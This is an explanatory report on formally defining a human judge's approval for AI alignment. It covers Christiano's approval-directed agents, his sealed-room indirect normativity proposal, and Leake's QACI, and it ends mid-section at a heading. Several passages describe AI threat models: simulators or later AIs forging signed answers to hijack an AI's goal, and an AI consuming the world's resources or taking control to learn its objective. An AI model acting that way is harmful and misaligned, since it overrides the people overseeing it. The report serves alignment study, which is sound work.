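# Sealing a human judge off from the world to make approval a well-defined function

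## Approval as a function, and why a living person does not supply one

Approval-direction is a proposed way of guiding an artificial agent. At each step, the agent takes the action that a particular person would rate most highly, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in a 2014 essay that survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website that hosted a copy of his writings on AI control. In the essay, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a person called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The expected rating is the average of the ratings Arthur thinks possible, each weighted by its probability. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer and sometimes the operator; this report calls him the judge.

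The real Hugh does not normally rate anything. In Christiano's picture, he relaxes on the beach while a hypothetical Hugh does the rating. Much of the appeal is that a hypothetical Hugh can spend longer on each decision than any real person could, he can have assistants and powerful computers, and one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. But Hugh's judgment limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. If Arthur plays chess under this rule, it makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win.

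Everything then depends on the phrase "the rating that Hugh would give", which reads as if each action had one such rating or, in mathematical terms, as if Hugh's approval were a function.

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each permitted input. A month's name determines its number of days for every month except February, which can have 28 or 29, so the number of days is not a function of the name alone. We can make it a function by adding the year as a second input, or by assuming that every year is a common year. An approval function would take an action as input and output the single rating the judge would give it. Hugh's actual approval is not a function of the action, because he could give more than one rating to nearly any action.

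### The convoy

Suppose Arthur manages transport and is deciding whether to send a convoy over a mountain pass tonight. Hugh must approve or refuse. A weather report warns of a storm on the pass, but it may not have reached Hugh. He refuses if it has, and otherwise approves because the town on the far side is short of supplies. Hugh's rating of the same action therefore depends on whether the report reached him, even if he takes equal care in both cases.

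The report is only the most visible missing input. The morning news may have led with a bus that slid off another mountain road. Hugh may look up the pass and learn that it has new snow fences, or he may find nothing. He may phone a driver who has crossed it forty times, or a cautious sister who has never seen it. He may have slept badly. He might also give a different answer after three hours than after ten minutes, because by then he has realized that the trucks also have to come back. Hugh's rating is therefore a function of the action together with the news, what he looks up, whom he asks, his mood, how long he takes and no doubt other things, rather than of the action alone.

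Arthur works with expected ratings, but it cannot resolve this just by averaging over the cases, because there is no fact for it to be uncertain about. There would be one if a real report had gone to a real desk and Arthur could not tell whether Hugh had read it. But the Hugh in the rule is hypothetical. He never considered the convoy, so no fact settles whether he had the report in front of him. Whoever writes the definition has to stipulate whether he did, or at least how likely it is.

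An example from Christiano shows how much the stipulation can affect Arthur's choice, although he uses it to make a point about how Hugh should award ratings. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so Arthur drives and takes a risk that few passengers would accept. Christiano suggests that Hugh rate the action as it looked beforehand, giving crossing a high mark only if Arthur knew the bridge to be safe. He also suggests ratings that reflect the stakes. If crossing earns 1 when the bridge is sound and 0 when it fails, and waiting earns 0.995 in either case, then waiting has the higher expected rating, 0.995 against 0.99, and Arthur waits. Arthur's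 choice therefore depends on how Hugh rates and what information he uses, even when the risk of collapse and Arthur's rule for choosing stay the same. A definition of approval has to specify both to settle what Arthur does.

### How far real ratings wander

The evidence is mixed on how much a single person's ratings vary when the thing rated stays the same. One annotator in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) scored a set of pictures and scored them again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The disagreements seemed to come from the annotator, who had grown more critical of errors in how the images represented people, and not from any ambiguity in the images. The number deserves little weight because it comes from one person, but the example is relevant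 because the ratings changed while the images stayed the same.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found people steadier. Annotators there judged how alike two pieces of text were, on a five-point scale, and after a substantial delay met some of the same pairs in reversed order. Of 24 repeat judgments, 16 matched exactly for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. For most purposes that is respectable. A function, though, allows no misses at all, and here between a fifth and a third of the second answers differed from the first. (Strictly, the reversed order made the input slightly different too.)

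Neither task is much like the convoy, which asks for a judgment about risk to some people and benefit to others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about questions of that sort in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's ratings. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They also cite experiments in which people chose differently when told "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases carry the same information. In two existing collections of ratings, they found that leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6%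 of prompts. They grant that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than another.

If an approval function takes a description of an action as its input, then two wordings of the same action are two inputs, and Hugh can rate them differently while the function remains well defined. Fixing all the circumstances would guarantee a single answer about the convoy. But if Hugh had no settled view about convoys, that answer would depend on whatever those circumstances happened to bring to mind, so it might not express a preference.

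### Why anyone would want an exact definition

People handle vague hypotheticals all the time, but whether a machine could depends on what it understands. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano contrasts an easy case with a hard one. In the easy case, the designers have a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. They ask it what Hugh would answer if he "understood the current situation", had to score the action from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. They repeat the question for every available action and take the one with the highest expected answer. The question does not mention a weather report, but a competent reader would assume that someone who understood the situation had seen it. The designers can also replace Hugh with a better judge just by describing one.

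The hard case is a "math intuition module", Christiano's term for a system that can assess only perfectly precise statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output on a certain input. Such a system has no concept of Hugh, of situations, or of understanding a situation. About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote the approval function as V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider the action a to be good "upon reflection". He noted that defining V formally requires formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". Defining the operator means specifying one particular human to a machine that does not yet have the concept of a human. He called defining reflection "a tricky philosophical problem", because it requires working out, from a physical system that computes, what that system really wants or what it would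 do if it made no mistakes.

Other human concepts pose the same difficulty. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives the example of a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts only postpones the work, because the definition must end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

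An exact definition is needed only in the hard case, which Christiano did not expect to face in pure form. He thought that people and machines would come to share some concepts but not others, and he was "pretty hesitant" about his own formal definitions. He preferred to train systems on examples of real people's ratings, and later work has mostly done the same. For example, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on an overseer's approval of each step instead of feedback from the step's results. Present language models are also much closer to the easy case than to the hard one. Engineers therefore have less need for an exact definition than they seemed to in 2014.

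It keeps some force for a different reason. Nobody can prove, or even carefully check, that a system chooses the actions that maximize V until V is well defined. A machine might fill the gaps in "what Hugh would say" as sensibly as a person would, but sensible people would fill some of them differently. They might disagree, for example, about whether the Hugh who "understood the current situation" knows only what Arthur knows or also what Arthur failed to find out. In the bridge example, the answer could determine whether Arthur drives.

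### Rating actions and rating futures

Approval-direction belongs to a family of proposals that Bostrom named indirect normativity. The designers describe a procedure for finding out what is good, rather than writing down the answer, and direct the machine to the result. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of directing it to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. This approach is attractive because the designers need not know what is good themselves. But they must describe the right procedure, so the vagueness about Hugh is again a problem.

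Approval functions differ in what the judge rates. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* compares two. U takes a possible world, meaning an entire way things might go, and returns a number for how good Christiano would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. U′ does the same for a possible action. A machine guided by U has to work out which worlds each action might lead to and how probable they are, and its designers must commit to some account of what "lead to" means. A machine guided by U′ leaves those questions to the reflecting judge.

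Christiano argues that U′ is also much easier to define. To rate a whole future, Hugh would have to evaluate perhaps billions of years of history, in worlds as strange to him as ours would be to the first farmers. He would probably have to become a very different person to do it well. To rate tonight's convoy, he has to think about a road and some trucks, and he needs to think about the consequences only as well as Arthur can. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Enough reflection would reveal which one, but the judge only has to say which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think. The judge must know everything the agent knows, "and nothing more".

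To meet that standard, Hugh must have the weather report if Arthur has read it. Otherwise Arthur will correctly predict that an uninformed Hugh would approve, and will send the trucks into a storm that it knows about. The rule does not let Arthur veto a decision based on its own view of the weather, although Christiano says that Arthur acts only when a decision looks good to both of them. The standard becomes harder to meet as agents improve. Hugh can read a forecast in a minute, but he could not take in over an evening what an agent has learned from ten thousand of them. Christiano regarded it as a "big open question" whether a judge with AI assistants could be well enough informed.

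### Closing the room

Even when Hugh is fully informed, his approval can vary with his mood, a phone call or the morning's news. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano removes this variation by stipulation. He defines his considered judgment on a question as the answer he would write after a few days with a computer, free to write programs, run experiments or consult a friend. He notes that the answer also depends on "me and my environment, but let's hold those fixed", so the same few days repeat for every question.

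This is the second of the February remedies. It is sound as a stipulation, but it has to hold too much fixed. If Hugh may call a friend about the convoy, the definition must specify what the friend would say, which depends on what the friend has read and whom the friend has spoken to. If he may run an experiment, it must specify the result. The environment grows to include most of the world, so anyone defining Hugh's approval in precise statements has to define the world as well.

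The rest of this report considers one remedy, which is to make the judge's environment small. The judge is placed in a closed room with a computer, physically or in a simulation, and receives nothing from outside except a description of the action to be rated. Christiano (2012) had already placed a hypothetical person in such a room in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The definition of approval no longer has to include the telephone or the newspaper, because neither is in the room. If the judge and the room start out the same every time, and chance plays no part, the rating depends only on the description, as a function requires.

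Sealing the room keeps out the bus accident that would have frightened Hugh for no good reason, but it also keeps out the driver who has crossed the pass forty times, and the weather report unless somebody thought to put it in the file. The result also may not represent the Hugh outside. The man in the room has Hugh's memories and, at the outset, Hugh's opinions, but he answers in conditions that the Hugh outside has never lived in and may never have agreed to. The philosophical essay *On the limits of idealized values* argues that a person's hypothetical selves cannot tell that person what to value unless the person chooses to let them. If that is right, the room can make Hugh's rating definite, but it cannot give that rating authority over the convoy.

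## Christiano's recorded person in a hypothetical room

Defining a sealed judge exactly requires defining both the person and the room in mathematical terms. Christiano tried this in the 2012 essay. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, the result was the first exactly specified goal to be "not terrible", meaning that a machine could pursue it without further restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI, and he advised against running one on it. The proposal did attract exact objections, which he had hoped its exactness would at least achieve.

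Philosophers might need centuries to work out what is good, and Christiano thought the danger of catastrophe was too pressing to wait for them. He therefore used a hypothetical person, who can take as long as he needs.

### From a brain to a number

Suppose the designers choose Hugh and record him. The record might list everything that reaches his senses over some period and everything he does in response, or it might consist of detailed images of his brain. They then define H as the simplest model of Hugh that fits the record. The record shows only how Hugh responded to situations he actually met, but H gives a response to any input, including the inputs of a room Hugh has never entered.

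The room, T, contains little besides a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Such a computer is easier to define than a real one, which has too many physical details to describe completely. Mathematicians have had exact definitions of ideal computers since the 1930s. Christiano said the definition could use a Turing machine (an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules) or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.

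The designers then connect the two, so that whatever T displays becomes an input to H and H's response becomes an input to T, until H submits a final answer. The definitions of H and T determine every step, and therefore the answer, even if nobody ever carries out the calculation. In Christiano's informal illustration, the person has a hundred years to think. In the full version he also has the unlimited computer, and Christiano expected him to start by building pleasant surroundings and some colleagues.

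Christiano thought that the process would probably output a single number, and that the AI's goal would be to make that number as high as possible. People often summarize the proposal differently, saying that Hugh writes out a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every way the world might go, and that the AI then maximizes this function.

Arthur can raise the number even though it is mathematically fixed, because Arthur is a program and Hugh can use his unlimited computer to simulate Arthur and the world around it. Suppose Hugh simulates the night of the convoy and decides to submit 0.9 if Arthur keeps the trucks at home and 0.2 if it sends them into the storm. His answer then depends on what Arthur's program does. By choosing to keep the trucks at home, Arthur makes it true that the calculation returns 0.9.

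This room has a tighter seal than an approval function needs. An approval function takes a description of an action as input, but nobody gives Hugh one. If he wants to know about the convoy, he has to find our world among all the worlds his computer could simulate, and then find the convoy in it. The seal does protect him from Arthur, who cannot send him a message because the calculation takes no input. One early reader worried that the AI might get the hypothetical person to choose a goal that was easy to satisfy. Arthur's reasoning could reach Hugh only if Hugh chose to simulate it, so he would need to be careful about what he ran.

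Hugh could also spoil the definition by accident. If he types a program that never finishes, the terminal may hang and he may never submit an answer, in which case the number Arthur is supposed to maximize is undefined. Christiano suggested that T could stop any program that ran for more than, say, a million years, but a fixed limit would conflict with his aim of eventually letting Hugh run programs of any length. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will finish, so there is no perfect alternative, and Christiano was content to make the accident unlikely.

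The proposal never had a settled name. Some people called it "paul-boxing", and when someone asked online what that was, Christiano separated two ideas in it. The first was to put a person in a box and define that person as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". He said Bostrom called this "the crypt", which he found unflattering, though he had no better name. The second idea, which he thought was probably more important, was to find out what someone values by working out what that person would do in favourable surroundings. He had been calling this "explicit" extrapolation. By then he thought that later proposals had mostly superseded the box and that it had not really been necessary in the first place.

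### The shortest program that fits

The word "simplest" also needs an exact definition, and the usual one is based on program length. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 is simple because a one-line program can print it. For a million digits from coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that lists them all. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

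A model of Hugh has to respond to inputs as well as produce outputs, so its definition must include both. Let x₁ be everything Hugh has sensed up to the first moment of the record and y₁ what he does at that moment, and so on up to xₙ and yₙ. H is then the shortest program p for which p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n. The designers also have to name a programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another, and they need a rule for choosing between equally short programs.

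If the record is long enough, the shortest program that fits it should resemble Hugh. A program could also fit the record perfectly by storing a table of everything he did during the recording and responding to anything new with "approve", without modeling how he thinks. But the table grows with every new entry, whereas a program that reproduces Hugh's way of thinking has to contain it only once, so the table eventually becomes longer.

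The record may have to be very long. Suppose a good model of Hugh takes 10 billion bits, and each of his recorded answers contains 1,000 bits that no program could predict without such a model. A table of his answers would become longer than the model only after 10 million answers, which would take Hugh about 274 years at a hundred a day. With a shorter record, the shortest program might be a crude model of Hugh plus a list of exceptions. These illustrative figures suggest why designers might prefer images of his brain to transcripts of his conversation, since a brain scan could capture far more about him in an afternoon.

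### Programs that fit and are not Hugh

Even with a longer record, the simplest description of a person's behaviour could fail to be a description of the person. Christiano (2011) described several ways this could happen in *Hazards for formal specifications*, four months before the essay on indirect normativity.

One of them requires only that the universe be deterministic and have a short description. The laws of physics might fit in a few pages, and the universe's initial state might be simple too. A program could then simulate all of history and report what happens where Hugh is sitting during the recording. The program could easily be shorter than a list of the connections in his brain, and it would fit the record perfectly because its simulation would contain the real Hugh.

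A program that simulates history would be useless for this purpose, because the designers want to know what Hugh would do in a room he never entered. The program can output what the real Hugh did next, regardless of the inputs they supply. If he went out to buy fish the following morning, it can output that, whatever the terminal displays. The designers could require a program that shows the simulated Hugh the terminal's display, but they would have to specify which part of the simulated universe was Hugh and where his eyes were. They had appealed to simplicity to avoid having to specify such things.

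Christiano's other hazards involve agents with much more computing power than the person in the record. Suppose such an agent, in some possible world, has simulated Hugh's recording session and can predict everything he will do in it. A program that simulates this agent's world and outputs the agent's predictions will also fit the record. Once the record ends, the agent can make the outputs whatever it likes. If this program were the shortest, the agent would be choosing the goal of any AI built on the definition, so it would have an obvious motive to arrange this. An agent that could alter the person's surroundings could also control the result of the experiment without the person noticing. Christiano considered changes to the measure of simplicity and more specific models of computation that might address individual hazards, but none seemed to him a ready solution to the whole problem.

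How much these hazards matter depends on facts nobody knows. The history program is the shortest only if physics is compact enough. If some events are truly random, the program must also list their outcomes, which could make it enormous. The scheming simulator requires a world that is simple to describe and has an inhabitant who cares about the result. These are big assumptions, but a designer who wanted to prove the AI safe would have to rule out the possibility.

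Another worry is that a person is too fragile to define this way, since a small error in a model of a brain might produce something quite unlike that brain. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argued that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and the observations rule it out. He seems right about ordinary mistakes. But the argument doesn't apply to the history program or the simulator, which predict every item in the record correctly and go wrong only after it ends, when there are no more observations to test them against.

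Designers could avoid some impostors by considering only programs of a suitable form, such as networks of simulated neurons with marked places for the senses. They would then have to decide what a model of Hugh should contain. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that each such decision is an ethical one, and gives hunger as an example. Its author sees a reason to leave hunger out, being less charitable and thinking less clearly when hungry. But people's capacity to go hungry also seems to be part of what makes them care about others who do. Designers could instead let the model feel hunger but make no decisions while hungry. The author expects the model's conclusions to depend strongly on such choices, especially after it has run for hundreds of years.

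This objection does more damage to a hand-built model than to Christiano's. Under his definition, nobody has to decide whether the model includes hunger, because a program must reproduce any effects hunger had on Hugh's behavior to fit the recording. But the designers still have to decide about hunger when they specify the room, because H takes signals from a stomach as input and T supplies H's inputs. They might keep Hugh permanently well fed, give him meals at set times, or leave the signals out, which could feel unlike anything he has experienced.

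### Reasoning about a calculation that nobody runs

Suppose the shortest program really is Hugh and the room suits him. Arthur still could not run the calculation, because it would involve simulating a human brain for a century or more, along with everything Hugh chose to do on a computer more powerful than any that could exist. Christiano answered that Arthur does not need to run it and can instead reason about what the result would probably be.

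Mathematicians can often estimate the result of a calculation that is far too long to run, even when the result's finer details are out of reach. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Hugh's conclusion to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That limit has more than 10^29 decimal digits, so nobody could write it out, let alone test the numbers below it one at a time. The prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are among large numbers, still gives the count to within about one part in 10^30, but nobody knows whether the count is odd or even.

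For many purposes, Arthur might need only the rough size of the number. Christiano pointed out that people cannot run the calculation either, but are confident about some of its results. Hugh would surely give a low number to a world in which the AI tortured people. If Arthur can reason as well as a person, it can reach the same conclusion and avoid torture from the start, long before it knows Hugh's views on anything subtle.

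A critic responded by proposing to give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain images, long enough that no other set of images would share it. A hash is a fingerprint of data that is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from it. The definition of H would then begin by searching all possible sets of images for the one that matches the hash, and would otherwise stay the same.

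The new definition is as exact as the old one and picks out the same Hugh, who spends the same century in the room and submits the same number. People who know where the hash came from can still say that he would disapprove of torture. But an AI that has only the definition and cannot break the hash knows only that its goal depends on some data with a certain fingerprint. It cannot tell whether the data describe Hugh or a lobster. The critic concluded that designers cannot safely assume an AI can reason about its goal in every way that people can.

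Christiano's essay suggested that if the AI could not work out Hugh's views unaided, it might notice that people are good at predicting one another and either borrow their methods or ask them. The critic thought that borrowing the methods would already require a usable model of a human being, and that asking would require the AI to use words such as "torture". The proposal was supposed to work without anyone having defined those words for the AI. The critic also doubted that an AI with modest computing power could build such a model even from the brain images in plain form, but admitted to having no strong argument that it could not.

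The objection shows that an exact definition is not enough, but it does not show that Arthur would be stuck. Christiano hoped that an AI would realize roughly what its definition was for and learn about it by watching people. Even with the hash, Arthur might find out that its designers had once scanned Hugh, a man who worked down the corridor. It could then get to know him as a colleague would and make sensible guesses about what he would conclude after a century of thought. A system that had already learned a great deal about people from other sources would have a head start. But Arthur's knowledge would then come from its acquaintance with people, and the exact definition would only specify that its guesses are about Hugh. Anyone who wanted exactness to prove that Arthur would behave well would still have to show that the guesses were good.

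Even if Arthur's early guesses are good, it has a reason to improve them. It does not need to run the whole calculation, but more computing power would help it learn more about the result, and computers take up land and electricity that people are using. Early readers worried that an AI might consume much of the world to find out what its goal was. Others replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take control could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. That reply assumes Arthur already knows that Hugh would object to the destruction, the kind of knowledge the hash objection puts in doubt.

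Engineers usually train a system by letting it try something and then telling it how well it did. They couldn't do that here, because nobody can compute Hugh's number for even one example. Some years later, Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an AI with a goal defined so abstractly, though he maintained that people can pursue such goals. Someone told to maximize the result of an elaborate process of reflection that nobody can compute could still make an honest attempt, mostly by staying alive and gathering resources while working out what the result might be. He thought an AI that did the same might be good enough. But he had come to regard the whole approach as a plan B at best, to be used if methods with more direct feedback failed.

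### A few hours at a desk

By 2014, when he wrote about Arthur and Hugh, Christiano wanted much less from the hypothetical judge. He worried that a person's priorities might change if they thought for a very long time or discovered they were inside a thought experiment. He thought this problem was particularly severe for his own 2012 proposal, whose process of reflection he called "truly outlandish". Instead, he suggested something like what he would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions".

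A century is about 877,000 hours, so a judge who has three hours gets less than 1/290,000 of that time. Christiano saw the shorter time as an advantage because a few hours are close to real life, are much easier to predict, and give the judge little chance to pursue a line of thought that nobody anticipated.

The long version is defensible if reflection converges, so that a person who thinks for long enough reaches the same conclusions whatever route he takes. In 2012 Christiano proposed letting Hugh continue until that had probably happened. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that the right goal might be so clear that almost anyone would find it given enough time, but treats this as too uncertain to stake the future on. If reflection does not converge, someone has to decide when Hugh should stop, and the essay questions whether anyone has reliable intuitions about how long to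 run the simulation. At the desk, the length of time is still arbitrary, but it matters less, because most people would expect to rate a convoy much the same after three hours as after four.

The desk is also easier on the model. The evidence for H is a record of Hugh in familiar surroundings. A few hours of desk work resemble that record closely, so a program that fits the record has a good chance of being right about the desk as well. Nobody has ever recorded a man alone with an infinitely powerful computer. Whatever H does there is an extrapolation, and small inaccuracies in the model would have a century in which to grow. (A simulator that was waiting for the record to end could still misbehave at the desk. Familiar surroundings help with honest errors only.)

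The two judges also have different jobs. In the 2012 definition, Hugh submits a number that will govern everything a powerful AI does. If he gets it slightly wrong, the AI pursues the slightly wrong goal with all its ability, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that the result could look nothing like what he intended. The essay appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they start maximizing it. In the 2014 version, Hugh rates one action at a time. Christiano imagined him being so apathetic that he considered each action only superficially. Arthur would then behave lackadaisically, and someone would notice and could correct the mistake. Christiano also expected that people could move from simple judges to more powerful ones in small steps, helped at each step by the AI systems they already had, whereas the 2012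 definition goes straight to the strangest judge.

For most purposes, then, the desk looks like the better choice, but it lacks a definition. Christiano only suspected that such an afternoon could be defined, and he did not attempt it. The 2012 room is strange partly because it could contain only things that mathematics can specify completely, such as an infinite computer. A desk under completely normal conditions cannot be specified this way because it has a window and a telephone, so the definition would again have to include the outside world. Covering the window, disconnecting the telephone and locking the door would make the desk easier to define, but Hugh's conditions would no longer be completely normal.

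## Two other designs: a replaced question and a locked office

A judge who isn't sealed off from the world is hard to define only if somebody has to describe that world. A designer could instead point to a real desk on a particular day and let the laws of physics determine what surrounds it. Tamsin Leake develops such a definition, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. Orthogonal, the research organization where Leake worked on it, called QACI its best candidate for a formal goal, meaning a goal written entirely in mathematics.

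Suppose Hugh is the person it points to. Before anyone switches Arthur on, Hugh's computer generates an enormous file of random data, and Hugh opens it at once. He sees only noise, but he has resolved that if the file contains a readable question, he will work on it for about a week and save his answer in another file. QACI defines his answer to any question as the file he would have saved if the random data had been that question. In an earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the person answers a real question, and the definition uses the question and answer files as a guide for finding answers to other questions.

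Arthur cannot influence what Hugh reads. The opening question is the same whatever Arthur does, so Arthur cannot word it to get a convenient answer.

### Finding the files

A mathematical definition cannot refer to Hugh's computer directly, so QACI searches for the file in every universe that a computer program could generate. The random data serve as an address, because a random file of several gigabytes is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else.

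A tiny universe shows how the replacement works. Suppose the whole world at one moment is the string 10110010, and the file is its first three digits, 101. A program f splits the world into the file and everything else, giving (101, 10010). Another program, g, joins the two parts. If g receives 011 instead of 101, it returns 01110010, which is the same world with a different file. In our universe, f and g would have to do this with a complete physical description of the world, in which the file is a pattern of charges in a memory chip.

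Other programs could also qualify as finding the file. One might flip each of the last three digits, 010, which also gives 101. For a random file of several gigabytes, such a program would need a list, as long as the file, of which digits to flip. Leake gives simple programs much more weight than complex ones, so these programs count for almost nothing.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, name the resulting search Loc. With their notation expanded into an ordinary sum, it is:

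Loc(α, δ, b, ξ)(γ) = Σ K⁻(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · 2⁻ⁿ · SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / [R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, g(b′, τ))]

Here b is the file to find and n is its length in bits. α is the universe's initial state together with the rules by which it develops, and ω is its state at some moment. δ assigns each ω a mass between 0 and 1, which is higher for moments the search should favour. A location, γ, is a rule that takes any n-bit file and returns the world with that file in place of b. K⁻ is larger for simpler pairs of programs. ξ is information that several searches can share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory, so that its complexity counts against them only once.

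The sum runs over every f, g and ω for which f(ω) = (b, τ), where τ is everything in the world except the file. It also runs over every n-bit file b′ that could replace b, and the factor 2⁻ⁿ averages over these. For each b′, γ(b′) must equal g(b′, τ), and f must recover b′ from the altered world. SimilarPasts is larger when the altered world shares more of its history with the original, and R counts the steps a program takes to run. The fraction is therefore larger for programs that run quickly and change little of the past. If several states contain the file, Loc keeps only those with the highest mass for each pair of programs.

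Once a search has found the question file at the location γq, the mass of a possible answer π to a replacement question q′ is:

QACI(α, γq, ξ, q′)(π) = Σ Loc(α, Ω→α(γq(q′)), Sign(π, q′), ξ)(γr)

The sum runs over every location γr where the answer might be. In the world γq(q′), Hugh's file contains q′, and Ω→α gives a mass to each state that could follow. Loc searches those states for Sign(π, q′), which is the answer preceded by a hash of the answer and the question. The hash is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. Without it, the search would return whatever strings were easiest to find, whether or not Hugh had written them.

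### The convoy as a QACI question

Suppose Arthur can only send the convoy or hold it. QACI starts from a fixed question. Leake and Persson suggest "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the random file. In the altered history, Hugh opens his file and finds that sentence. He cannot simply rate tonight's convoy, because his week is meant to end before Arthur starts, and nobody has forecast the storm yet.

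Hugh can write a rule instead. The definition treats his answer as a piece of mathematics and supplies it with α, γq, ξ, the original random file and two large files of observations, μ₁ and μ₂. The designers record μ₁ before the random file exists and μ₂ after it. Leake and Persson would fill them with things like Arthur's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model, mainly to help Arthur work out which universe it is in. If the designers also put tonight's weather report in μ₂, Hugh's rule can refer to it.

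Suppose he writes that sending scores 0.2 and holding scores 0.9 if μ₂ contains a storm warning for the pass, and that otherwise sending scores 0.9 and holding scores 0.3. The search finds this text with a valid signature. The real μ₂ contains the warning, so the rule gives a scoring function u with u(send) = 0.2 and u(hold) = 0.9.

The search may also turn up files that Hugh did not write. The final score is therefore an average over all the universes and locations:

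Score(a) = Σ w(u) · u(a)

where w(u) is the share of the mass behind the scoring function u. Suppose that Hugh's rule has 80% of the mass, and that the other 20% belongs to a forged rule that scores sending at 1 and holding at 0. Holding then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, sending gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, and Arthur holds the convoy. The forgery would need more than about 41% of the mass to send the trucks. Leake and Persson are not committed to a plain average, and they mention a bargaining method that might make it harder for one scoring function to threaten the others. Under either method, Arthur could not carry out the calculation and would have to guess its result, as in Christiano's 2012 proposal.

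Hugh can also get more than a week's thinking done. His answer may be a formula that calls QACI again, with his notes as the new question. The same week then starts over, and a Hugh who doesn't remember the previous run reads the notes and continues. About 5,200 weeks would equal the century in Christiano's illustration, although each Hugh would live through only one. Leake also suggests running many Hughs in parallel so that they can check one another's work. The formula may even include a calculation too long for any computer to finish, since the definition requires only that the result exist.

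### Strays and forgeries

Leake distinguishes two ways of finding the wrong file. In one, strings somewhere in the enormous collection of universes match by accident. Leake hopes that their scores will be noise that averages out. But *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that the noise could dominate instead. A pair of programs that works perfectly in the real world might return garbage in most altered ones, leaving few of Hugh's answers in the average.

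Deliberate forgeries are harder to dismiss. The altered history continues indefinitely after Hugh's week, and somebody in it may build a powerful AI that tries to control Arthur. The AI could fill its world with correctly signed answers that serve its purposes. The hash would not prevent this, because Hugh must be able to compute it and the AI could use the same equipment.

QACI's main defence is to prefer states soon after the question. In Leake and Persson's sketch of physics, a state's mass falls roughly with the square of the number of steps since the question, so a forgery made twenty years later would have about a millionth of the mass of an answer saved after a week. But Loc keeps only the highest mass for each pair of programs, not across all pairs. A forger could therefore store millions of answers in places and formats that other pairs would find, and each would add a little to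 the forger's total. Nobody has calculated whether that total would outweigh Hugh's answer, which depends on how simple those programs were.

A forger might also attack the question file. Leake worries that an alien intelligence could use quantum physics to produce every possible file, including Hugh's, and wants someone who knows more physics to check. The observation files are partly a precaution against such errors, since fewer wrong locations can match a search that has to find μ₁, the question and μ₂ in that order. *QACI the problem of blob location* considers restricting the search to intervals before the first instance of the AI, which would exclude later forgeries. It also raises a puzzle about what replacement means. If quantum events produced the random data, inserting a question might amount to finding another branch of history in which the same events spelled out the question.

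### What Hugh may use during the week

Neither the dialogue nor the formal version lists what the person may use. Hugh evidently has a computer. He must also be able to compute the hash, which Leake and Persson want to require more computation than Arthur can manage by any method. They suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and limiting Arthur to ordinary ones. Hugh would then need access to a quantum computer during his week.

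The rest of his circumstances are as they would have been. Leake considers the possibility that a truck hits the person during the interval, and says the interval still needs to be made safe against someone launching a dangerous AI during it. Neither could happen in a closed room. In the formula, Ω→α also develops the whole altered world, so Hugh can read the news, look up the snow fences and telephone his cautious sister. His world is the real one until he opens the file, and then it develops according to physics.

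QACI therefore starts Hugh from the same state for every question, but it doesn't seal him off. A quantum world can develop in more than one way from the same start, so the result is a distribution over answers. Hugh may approve in the futures where he reaches the driver who knows the pass and refuse in those where he reaches his sister. This answers the objection that no fact settles whom a hypothetical Hugh would have phoned, because QACI weights the possible calls by its model of physics and the designers don't have to stipulate how likely each one is. However, the definition has to include the outside world, which Christiano's room was supposed to leave out.

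Even the week-long limit is only Hugh's habit, since the formula contains no deadline. The formula gives earlier states more weight, and this applies to his own answers too. Other things being equal, an answer he saves after two days has about six times the mass of one he saves after five.

### A judge locked in with the agent

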